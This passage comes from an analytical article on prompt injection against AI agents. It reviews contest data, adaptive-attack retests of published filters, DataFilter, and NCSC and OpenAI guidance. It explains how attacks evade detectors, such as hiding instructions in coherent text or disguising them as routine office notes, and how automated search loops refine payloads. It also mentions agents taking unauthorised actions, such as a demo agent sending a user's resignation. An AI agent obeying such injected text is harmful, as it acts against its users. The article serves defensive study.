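| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 37% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Qwen2.5-3B | 41% | 45% |

The third classifier caught too few attacks for a useful comparison. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference. At the edges of Biswas's confidence intervals, caught attacks could be nearly twice as effective as missed ones, but the gap in the contest was almost fivefold. The other two classifiers let through between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked, so they didn't protect especially well against the dangerous ones.

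Part of the contest's gap comes from how the organisers counted. Spotlighting never flags an email, so every submission to a Spotlighting level counts as undetected, including crude ones that a classifier would have caught easily. Spotlighting also makes the model less likely to obey them. Some other submissions were not attacks, and an email with no payload is likely to go undetected and not trigger the tool. These submissions lower the success rate of the undetected group but aren't evidence about evasion.

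If harmless submissions never triggered the tool and all fell into the undetected group, they would need to make up about 79% of that group to explain the whole gap by themselves, turning a true rate of 19% into 4%. The Spotlighting levels reduce the number needed, but the size of that reduction can't be calculated from the totals alone. Comparing detected and undetected attacks within each non-Spotlighting level, with the harmless submissions removed, would give a much cleaner answer.

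The attackers' intentions probably account for some of the rest. The people who wrote the BIPIA injections weren't trying to get past Biswas's classifiers, so whether a classifier missed one was partly luck. The contestants changed their emails to avoid detection, and may have weakened the attacks by doing so. The tasks also differed. Many of Biswas's attacks only had to change the form of a summary, such as its language. A contestant had to make the model call a tool, which is further from what the user asked for and may leave less room for vague wording.

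Another of Biswas's experiments supports this explanation. He had a language model rewrite 91 of the injections as ordinary document prose, with four versions of each. For each classifier, he kept the version with the lowest score, which could be the original. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for Prompt-Guard-2 and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI-v2, but the attacks became much less effective. The originals worked on Qwen2.5-3B 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the versions chosen to evade Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those chosen to evade ProtectAI-v2. So *Confidently Wrong* also contains evidence of a trade-off between evasion and effectiveness when someone evades the detector on purpose.

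This rewriting seems to have left the attacker worse off. After it, 15.4% of the attacks both got past Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, and 16.5% did so against ProtectAI-v2. In the larger set of 210 unmodified attacks, the corresponding figures on the same model were 23% and 29%, though the comparison is rough because the two sets aren't identical. Rewriting could hurt the attacker because Biswas's procedure chose the version with the lowest detector score without checking whether it still worked. LLMail-Inject contestants learned whether each email got past the detector and whether it worked, so they could discard one that did only the first. Biswas regards his figures as a lower bound on what a better attacker could do.

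Attackers can also evade a filter without weakening the instruction, by placing it inside coherent text. ProtectAI-v2 gave a set of mildly worded injections an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone, but only 0.07 when they appeared inside ordinary documents. To check that length wasn't responsible, Biswas surrounded an instruction with 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless padding. The same instruction scored 0.007 with the coherent text and 0.600 with the padding. An email assistant normally reads coherent text, so this is a serious weakness in a classifier that screens email.

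On average, the classifiers gave the attacks they missed an attack probability below 1%. Biswas acknowledges that this is partly a result of his very low thresholds, since a missed attack must score below the threshold. But most of the missed attacks scored well below it, so if a company had a person review only the borderline cases, that person would seldom see these attacks.

Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that an attack will fail because it was altered to get past a filter. Rewriting an attack to hide it probably does make it less effective, which helps explain why so few contest submissions met all four conditions. But about 3,000 submissions in the first phase did meet them, and an attacker needs only one to succeed.

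### Later models and newly generated attacks

Most contest emails were tuned to two models that companies have since replaced, so Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks, unchanged, against later models. An email that took hundreds of attempts to get right on GPT-4o-mini may fail on a newer model because the newer model resists injections better, or merely because it responds differently to an odd piece of wording. The success rate in a replay is therefore a minimum for what the same contestants might achieve if they could adapt their emails to the new model.

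The attack methods may remain useful longer than the individual emails. The winning teams described several classes of attack, including imitations of the control markers a model uses to separate speakers, other markup, switches of language and random changes to characters. One contestant moved between these classes when the LLM judge detected his first approach.

Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into a taxonomy and used it to generate 500 new prompts. In one test, 18% of these prompts succeeded, and in another, 2% did. If each test used all 500, about 90 attacks worked in the first and 10 in the second. An attacker who can generate prompts automatically can keep trying even if 98% of them fail. A blocklist of the contest's emails would stop a new attack only if the attack resembled one of those emails closely enough to cross the blocklist's similarity threshold.

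## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapt

Contestants in LLMail-Inject could revise an email after every failure, but researchers who propose a new defence seldom test it against attackers who can do the same. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to each defence. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

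Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published the paper at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. Several of them work for Google, which owns Model Armor, one of the products they broke.

Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two jailbreaks. Spotlighting marks text in the prompt, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request in the prompt after the outside text. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to ignore injected instructions. Four of the defences are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

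### What the usual tests leave out

According to the paper, most tests of these defences use a weak attacker. Some researchers replay a fixed set of attacks from earlier work. Others run a generic automated attack with a small computing budget and don't adjust it to the defence. Either kind of test can give a defence a very good score that is a poor guide to how it would do against someone trying to break it.

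Static sets are especially misleading when the developers used similar attacks to build the defence. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has partly memorised its training examples is still somewhat useful on new ones, but an attacker can look for cases the examples didn't cover. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

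The researchers who retested the twelve defences draw on the history of image classifiers. For about a decade, researchers have published defences against images altered slightly to make a classifier err, and others have broken them with variants of simple, known attacks. An algorithm that needs little computing power can largely automate these attacks, because it can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount and check whether the classifier's error grows. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, and changing one word can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Automated attacks on language models are therefore slower and less reliable, so surviving one is only weak evidence that a defence is secure.

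Other papers reached similar conclusions. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences guarding a small open model, and concluded that a defence chosen for its static results can fail once an attacker optimises against it. The paper also proposes its own defence, which gives its authors a reason to make the older ones look weak, but the retest found the same result across all seven.

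### Access and computing power

How much an attacker can learn from a failed attempt depends on what the attacker can see. The paper distinguishes three levels of access:

- **White-box:** the attacker has the model itself, and can read its parameters and internal activations.
- **Black-box with scores:** the attacker can submit any text and see the numbers behind the result, such as the probability of an attack that a detector assigns to it.
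- **Black-box with output only:** the attacker sees the final text or verdict and nothing else.

The automated attack on the filters received the detector's score as well as its verdict. Contestants in LLMail-Inject never saw a score.

At every level, the paper assumes that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. This assumption is normal in security research, where a test is supposed to measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of resources. Encryption also depends on the attacker's limits, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can supply. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in this sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

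The assumption suits a study of whether a defence can be broken at all. A company choosing a filter also wants to know how much effort that would take, since a filter that made each attack require a day's computing would still deter many criminals. The paper doesn't set out to measure that effort, but it does report how many queries its attacks needed, and these figures are low.

### How the attacks improve

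All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more payloads.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the payloads, and start again.

The loop takes four forms. In the first, the attacker uses gradients, which show how a small change to the model's input would change the score. Computing them requires access to the model's internals, and because text changes a whole token at a time, they are only a rough guide to which token to replace. The paper describes this form as unreliable and reports using it against just one defence, which was designed to stop jailbreaks.

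Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the payloads. When a payload scores highly, the model receives a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make similar text more likely. Progress can be sudden. Against Data Sentinel, almost all of the first payloads failed, then a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined those.

Search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model write variations on the best ones, without changing the model's parameters. The researchers used search against all four filters and against Spotlighting.

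The last form relies on people. More than 500 entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. The organisers also paid a prize for the shortest successful payload in each challenge, which gave contestants a reason to keep trying after someone had succeeded.

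Without scoring, this loop would be blind guessing, because a program that learns only that an attempt failed can't tell which failures came close. The researchers therefore had a second language model grade each attempt based on how the target system responded. A detector's confidence score helps in the same way. A payload that lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.80 is still blocked, but the attacker can build on it in the next attempt.

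A graded score can also mislead the attacker. In one experiment, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, but the higher score didn't reflect how well the defence worked. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

### Results for the filters

The filter tests used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office described in the first section. In each task, a user asks an agent for something, and the attacker wants the agent to do something else. The search could make up to 800 queries per task, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked. The rates below are therefore per task and can't be compared directly with the email contest's 0.8%, which is per attempt.

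The paper puts the search's success above 90% against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Model Armor, and at 71% against PIGuard, when each guarded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its detailed results, rounded here to whole numbers, also cover other models and the effect on ordinary work:

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
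|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |

The static attack was a single well-known template. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced its success on Gemini, so those two filters were weak even against an attacker who didn't adapt. PIGuard is much better evidence for the paper's argument, because it stopped the static attack every time but the search still succeeded on 71% of tasks.

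The GPT-5 Mini results show even more clearly how static tests can mislead. With no defence, the model resisted the static attack on every task, but the search succeeded on 75% of them. A researcher who used the static attack to test a filter on this model would have recorded a perfect result even if the filter blocked nothing.

The filters did slow the search. Among the tasks where it succeeded on Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to between 21 and 46 with a filter, which is still very few for a program. Most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker who can make more would probably do better to start several searches than to prolong one.

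The paper concludes that most of the defences are completely broken. That is a little too sweeping for GPT-5 Mini, where Model Armor, PIGuard and Spotlighting each reduced the search's success by at least 19 percentage points. The authors expect that running several searches per task would raise the success rates, and they may well be right, but they didn't test it. They also report large differences between runs of the same search, which may be why Protect AI's detector seems to have made GPT-5 Mini slightly easier to attack.

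PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of the users' tasks, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion as much and gave less protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that these detectors would stay as resistant if tuned to a false positive rate that users would accept.

### Why routine notes are hard to flag

Many of the successful payloads looked like real office notes. They presented the attacker's action as an administrative task, such as a record update that company policy requires whenever staff change a calendar entry. Such a note contains no threat and doesn't tell the model to ignore anything. It would be harmless if the policy were real.

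A filter that reads only the text can't find out whether the policy exists. Suppose an attacker imitates genuine notes so well that the text alone doesn't reveal the difference. The filter must then flag the same share of the imitations as it does of the genuine notes:

recall on the imitations = false positive rate on the genuine notes

If imitations are indistinguishable from genuine notes, a filter that flags 1% of the genuine notes catches 1% of the imitations. To catch 90% of the imitations, it would have to flag 90% of the genuine notes. A larger model or more training examples can't improve this trade-off.

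Real payloads rarely imitate harmless text perfectly, so a good filter can do better than this. But the attacker's search keeps any change that lowers the detector's score, whether or not the attacker understands why it works. Text that resembles harmless office writing tends to score low, so the search pushes payloads towards it.

A detector can avoid this problem if it uses information beyond the text itself. *LLMail-Inject* recommends checking whom an instruction addresses, whether the action fits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. A note about record-keeping would then stand out if the user had asked only for a list of attendees. These checks work less well when the user has told the agent to do whatever a document requires, such as paying the bill in a file.

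### Spotlighting, and people compared with search

Attacks on Spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time in the paper's static test, but more than 95% of the time in its adaptive test. The 1% is mostly due to the model, MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

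The paper describes a version of Spotlighting that marks text with delimiters, the simplest of the three explained in the previous section. The email contest used random delimiters and put a random string between the words of the email. Neither study tested the third version, in which the application encodes the outside text, so the result above 95% may not apply to it.

People also got past Spotlighting, with 265 successful attacks. Their success rates per submission are hard to interpret because they depend on who chose to attack which version and how often they resubmitted something that had already worked. On one task, 28.8% of submissions worked on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43.7% worked with Spotlighting, while on Grok 4 the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Spotlighting probably didn't help attackers on Gemini and hinder them on Grok.

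To compare people with the automated search more fairly, the researchers looked at 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each.

This comparison was between many people and one run of an automated search. Usually somewhat fewer than 500 people attempted each scenario, and it counted as beaten if any of them succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two people. The search therefore performed about as well as a capable individual. Members of a large group try different ideas, and several independent searches might reproduce some of that advantage.

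A failed automated attack isn't enough to show that a defence works. The paper recommends that developers also try to break their own defence by hand and make it easy for other people to try.

### The dispute over stacking filters

Nasr and colleagues also claim that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, and that their attacks got through even several guardrails combined. If this is generally true, it is bad news for products like Copilot that rely partly on layered detection. But the combined defences in LLMail-Inject did much better than any single one, and nobody beat them on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase.

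The retest offers less evidence on this point than on the others. The researchers say they evaluated each defence in isolation, and none of their published results covers two detectors working together. The closest test combined a detector with a specially trained model by placing a filter in front of MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded on 96% of tasks against MetaSecAlign alone. With a filter added, the rate was 94% or 95% for two of the filters, 82% for Model Armor and 64% for PIGuard, a reduction of a third.

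The two studies also differ in several ways that affect the outcome:

| | Automated search, Nasr and colleagues | *LLMail-Inject* |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | One external defence at a time | One at a time, and four together |
| Feedback | Detector's score and verdict, and the agent's output | Pass or fail on each of four conditions |
| Budget | Up to 800 queries per task | No fixed total, but a limited rate of submission |
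| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, MetaSecAlign 70B | Phi-3-medium, GPT-4o-mini |
| What counts as success | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The email is retrieved and undetected, and triggers a tool call with the right details |
| Unit of the success rate | Tasks | Teams |

Feedback is probably the most important difference. Contestants who faced all four defences learned that something had detected their email, but not how close it had come to passing. The search needed a median of a few dozen queries to beat a filter, while successful contest teams needed an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier. Feedback may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks and statistics differ too much, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if feedback helps attackers.

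The retest and the contest also used different kinds of detector. At least three of the retest's four filters are small classifiers trained on similar material, so stacking them would add little if they tend to miss the same attacks. Unlike the retest's filters, the contest's combination also included a probe and an LLM judge, and the judge was its strongest single defence.

The contest's figures allow a rough check on whether its layers failed independently. In the hardest scenario on GPT-4o-mini, the share of teams that beat each defence alone was 60% for the classifier, 44% for the probe, 53% for Spotlighting and 32% for the judge. If beating one defence made a team no more likely to beat another, the share that beat all four would be roughly the product:

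0.60 × 0.44 × 0.53 × 0.32 ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

The actual share was 16.6%, about half the rate for the judge alone, so stacking helped. But it was nearly four times the share expected if the defences failed independently. Some teams were better than others at beating every kind of defence.

*LLMail-Inject* reproduces a leaderboard for one of the second phase's two scenarios. The leaderboard lists no team that beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini, but it lists only three that beat the judge alone. That difference is too small to show how much the other detectors added. Three teams also beat the full combination when it protected Phi-3, so the unbeaten result on GPT-4o-mini was partly due to the model behind the filters.

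This protection came with many false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the contest's detectors on 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron. No single detector flagged more than 5.7% of the emails, but the detectors together flagged 10%. The researchers acknowledge that this rate would be too high for a working product without further adjustment.

A small experiment in *Beyond Pattern Matching* illustrates the dispute. It used twenty attacks rewritten to avoid one detector, which then missed all of them. A larger collection of detectors, with its most sophisticated classifier switched off, still blocked fourteen of the twenty. With so few attacks, the true share blocked could plausibly lie between about 46% and 88%. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the collection as a whole, which a serious attacker would do next.

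The retest is enough to conclude that a single filter of the kinds it examined won't stop an attacker who can see its scores, even if the filter did well in static tests. It doesn't establish the same for a combination of different detectors whose scores are hidden. In the contest, such a combination held out for about five weeks against motivated people who received little feedback. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to test that combination against an automated search with full scores, but nobody has done so yet. I expect the combination would do worse than in the contest, though perhaps not as badly as the single filters.

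The kind of layer may matter more than the number of layers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations guarding secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary software to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. However, software can detect a known secret fairly easily, while checking whether an email an agent is about to send is legitimate is much harder.

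Nasr and colleagues left out one family of deterministic designs, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. They reasoned that most of their attacks were certain to fail against such a design, but that it suits only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing controls outside the model against an attacker who knows their rules, and warns that these controls could still fail as the earlier defences did.

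### The defenders' replies

Nasr and colleagues would still keep filters as one part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Most attackers may never run anything like the search described above, and a filter that stops copied payloads helps even if an expert could get past it.

Anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard and practise on a copy, so the objection that a real attacker doesn't see a detector's score is fair only for private systems. The results for MELON suggest that secrecy helps, but not enough to make a system safe. When MELON guarded Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks without details of how the defence worked, and on 95% with full details.

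Adaptive attacks are also taking less effort to write. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, had AI coding assistants read the code of three defences and write attacks against them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Limiting the number of attempts still helps. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget.

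### DataFilter, which removes injected text

Another reply is to build a better filter and test it against the same attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, published the same month as the retest. Most filters block a suspicious document, so the user loses anything useful in it. DataFilter tries to delete only the injected instructions and passes the rest to the main model.

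DataFilter is a small language model that reads the user's request together with the outside text, then copies out the text without the parts that look like injections. To train it, the researchers planted instructions at different points in about 19,000 ordinary examples and used the clean text as the correct answer. They also included untouched examples so that the model would learn to leave harmless text alone.

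The user's request turned out to be essential. An early version that didn't receive it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including many harmless ones. The finished version still makes mistakes. It removed cooking steps from a recipe and missed an injected demand for a bank transfer in a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay.

On AgentDojo's static attacks, DataFilter reduced the highest attack success rate against GPT-4o from 42.5% to 1.2%. With no attack present, the share of user tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4%, a much smaller loss than most of the retested filters caused.

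Wang and colleagues then ran two kinds of adaptive test. For the first, they wrote payloads by hand, addressed to DataFilter, to persuade it to leave the injection in place. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, these succeeded 15.7% of the time without DataFilter and never with it. On SEP, a collection of general instructions with other instructions planted in them, DataFilter reduced the success rate from 72.2% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and from 77.6% to 0.3% with a smaller Llama model.

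These results are encouraging, but the test was mild. The researchers wrote a handful of templates in advance and didn't revise them after each failure. On AgentDojo, the tailored payload was also much weaker than the standard attack it was based on, which succeeded 42.5% of the time on the undefended model.

For the second test, a co-author of the retest supplied results from its automated search. The model-generated attacks succeeded on 100% of tasks with no defence, 83% against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to find injections and then deletes them. DataFilter did best of the defences compared, but the comparison omitted PIGuard. The search had a 71% success rate against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with PIGuard as with DataFilter.

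PromptArmor's result is also relevant to the dispute over stacking defences. PromptArmor works much like an LLM judge, the strongest detector in the email contest, and the search-based attacker got past PromptArmor on most tasks. A judge might therefore do far worse against this attacker than it did against the contestants.

Wang and colleagues call the search "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario" because it assumes that the attacker knows the system and its defences. They accept that DataFilter can't withstand it. The payloads that got through were often disguised as a necessary step in the user's own task, and the same disguise worked against the retested filters. DataFilter offers good protection against attackers who reuse known methods, with little effect on ordinary work. An agent that can move money would still need another safeguard for the transfers.

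## The UK cyber agency's advice to reduce likelihood and impact

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to plan for prompt injections that succeed. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, gave the advice in the blog post that contains the example of the hidden line in a CV. He links to the retest of twelve published defences from two months earlier, but his main argument is about how language models process text and doesn't depend on any experiment. He therefore recommends reducing both the likelihood that an attack succeeds and the harm it can do.

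### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

In David C's experience, many security specialists assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. The two are similar in that text supplied as data ends up acting as an instruction. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. A website might ask for a customer's name and paste whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up the customer. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

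SQL injection has a reliable remedy, the parameterised query:

1. The program gives the database a command with a blank where the name should go.
2. The database works out the structure of the command.
3. The database puts the visitor's text in the blank.

By the third step the query's structure can no longer change, so the database treats the text as a name even if it looks like a command, and nobody has to recognise an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* likewise points out that better recognition of malicious queries did not solve SQL injection.

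Parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, so the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV are both parts of the same sequence. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to favour the recruiter's instructions. These measures make the model less likely to obey the hidden line in the CV, but they don't give it a separate input that can hold only data. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that developers can mitigate SQL injection.

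David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. For example, a printing service might have permission to write to any file on a computer, and a user who can't change the payroll file might ask the service to save its output there. The usual fix is for the service to check whether the user has permission to change that file. A language model can't reliably make such a check, because a request from its user and a request in a stranger's email reach it in the same form. He therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

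Here he says that the risk can't be mitigated, which is a stronger claim than "very possible" and more than his argument about tokens supports. That argument shows only that the model itself doesn't enforce the distinction. Ordinary software around the model can still check what the model is about to do, and much of his practical advice relies on such checks.

### The four groups of measures

David C's recommendations follow a European technical standard for AI security and fall into four groups: awareness, design, making attacks harder, and monitoring.

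The agency's advice starts with awareness, because many web developers still don't know how prompt injection works. The people responsible for an organisation's risks also need to understand that no product will remove this one. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the agency says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

He considers design the most important. If a model can call a tool, the designer should consider what an attacker could do with direct access to it, and use deterministic controls to limit the damage. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An outsider has no right to read an employee's files, so a model that has read an outsider's email shouldn't be able to read them either. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak.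 Applied strictly, it would also stop Copilot from using those files to draft a reply to a customer, which is one of the more useful things an office assistant can do.

Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text, as Spotlighting does. David C warns against deny-lists and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises them to prefer vendors who understand that they can only reduce it.

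Monitoring can help because attackers usually need several tries. If an organisation logs the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, a run of failed calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Monitoring helps less when the attacker can practise on a separate account, which the winner of the email contest said a real attacker would do.

The NCSC's later advice is more specific about agents. In May 2026 it and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guidance suggests that organisations consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic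 AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. It also advised them to run higher-risk agents in sandboxes (closed environments with limited outside connections), give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and be able to halt it immediately.

### Likelihood and impact as a calculation

David C gives no formula. A standard way to combine likelihood and impact is to calculate an expected loss, the average loss over some period:

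expected loss = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

In an invented case, a company's email assistant can read an employee's whole mailbox and write to any address. Attackers send it 1,000 malicious emails a year, 2% of them work, and each success costs the company £20,000 on average. The company could buy a better filter, which would halve the probability of success. Or it could restrict the assistant's privileges so that it reads only the current conversation and writes only to colleagues, which would reduce the average cost of each success to £2,000.

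| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 2% | £20,000 | £400,000 |
| Better filter | 1,000 | 1% | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| Fewer privileges | 1,000 | 2% | £2,000 | £40,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 1% | £2,000 | £20,000 |

With different numbers, the two measures could rank the other way. But the saving from the filter is also easier to lose. If attackers find wording that the new filter misses, the probability of success goes back to 2% and the expected loss to £400,000. The saving from fewer privileges remains, because no wording in an email can make the assistant write to outsiders if it doesn't have that ability.

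Removing privileges also has a cost if employees then have to send outside messages themselves. If this takes £100,000 worth of their time a year, the total rises to £140,000, which is still less than the £200,000 with the filter. If it took more than £160,000 worth of time, the filter would be the better choice, at least until attackers adapted. The filter would add costs too, because employees would lose time to its false alarms.

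Monitoring can reduce the number of attempts, for instance by blocking a sender after several failures. Reducing privileges can too, if some attackers decide the target is no longer worth the trouble. But organisations would struggle to put real numbers into the formula. The email contest measured the probability of success for one simulated assistant, but there is no comparable measurement of how many attacks an ordinary company receives or what a successful one costs.

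### Attackers who look for the failing case

An average probability can make a system look much safer than it is. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector which catches 99% of attacks still gets "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Willison adds that if websites had relied on defences against SQL injection that failed 1% of the time, attackers would have broken into them almost at once. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also by Willison, gives the same verdict on products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

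The formula hides this problem when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose the mailbox contains a single secret worth £1 million. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the formula gives an expected loss of £20 million because it counts the theft of the same secret twenty times. The correct calculation multiplies the value of the secret by the probability of at least one success. The first section's formula for independent attempts puts that probability at practically 100%, and at more than 99.99% with the better filter. The better filter halves each attempt's chance of success but reduces the expected loss by only about £43. Even a filter that let through an average of one attempt in 5,000 would leave an 18% chance of losing the secret over 1,000 attempts.

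Willison's argument is strongest when attempts take little effort and the attacker has chosen a particular target. It is weaker for criminals who send the same text to thousands of companies, since a filter that stops that text protects all its users at once. A company can still use expected loss for both kinds of attacker, but it needs a separate probability for each. His objection applies mainly to efforts to reduce likelihood, so it gives a company more reason to follow the NCSC's other recommendation and limit the harm.

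### OpenAI's comparison with fraud

OpenAI has reached much the same position as the NCSC. Two weeks after David C's post, it published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent mode lets a model read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Social engineering means deceiving people into doing something harmful, for example by posing as a bank employee on the phone.

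OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses in Atlas, using reinforcement learning, one of the methods used in the retest. The attacker tries versions of an injection on a simulator before choosing one, and the simulator returns a full record of how the browser agent would reason and act. OpenAI doesn't show users this reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outsiders. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the surrounding safeguards.

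In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. After finding attacks of this class, OpenAI released a newly trained model to all Atlas users. It gave no attack success rate before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped. Searching for attacks and training against them is well suited to finding weaknesses before criminals do, but it still only lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging".

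OpenAI put more emphasis on impact in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, published in March 2026. Early injections could be blunt commands on a web page. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, and that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually don't catch fully developed attacks.

The post includes an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company reorganisation and claimed that the reader's assistant had authority to send an employee's details to a compliance service. OpenAI states that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request, which asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about the process for new employees. Such a broad request gives an agent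 good reason to follow up whatever an email suggests. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of trials. The 50% figure therefore shows that a message written like office correspondence could work very well in favourable conditions, but it isn't an estimate of how often attacks on ChatGPT succeed.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. Training won't enable the employee to catch every customer who lies, so the company limits refunds and enforces the limit in software. For agents, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source, such as an outsider's email, lets an attacker influence the agent. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as sending data to an unknown website. A control called Safe Url is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it obtained during the conversation.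 It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with fraud. Fraud exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, and companies can train people to be more careful, whereas the weakness behind prompt injection is part of the technology. On this view, OpenAI's comparison shifts some of the responsibility for a technical flaw onto users, or at least makes the flaw seem acceptable. OpenAI does ask quite a lot of users in the December post, which advises them to stay logged out of websites where possible, give narrow instructions and check confirmation requests carefully.

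Part of this objection is right. A meaningless string of characters can change a model's behaviour, though no office worker would obey it. An email that fools a model can also work against all of the millions of people who use it, whereas employees differ in what they fall for. But the comparison with the refund limit doesn't excuse OpenAI. The employer sets that limit, and the employee doesn't have to spot every liar. By the same reasoning, the company that builds the system is responsible for limiting the damage.

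### Designs that keep outside text from choosing the action

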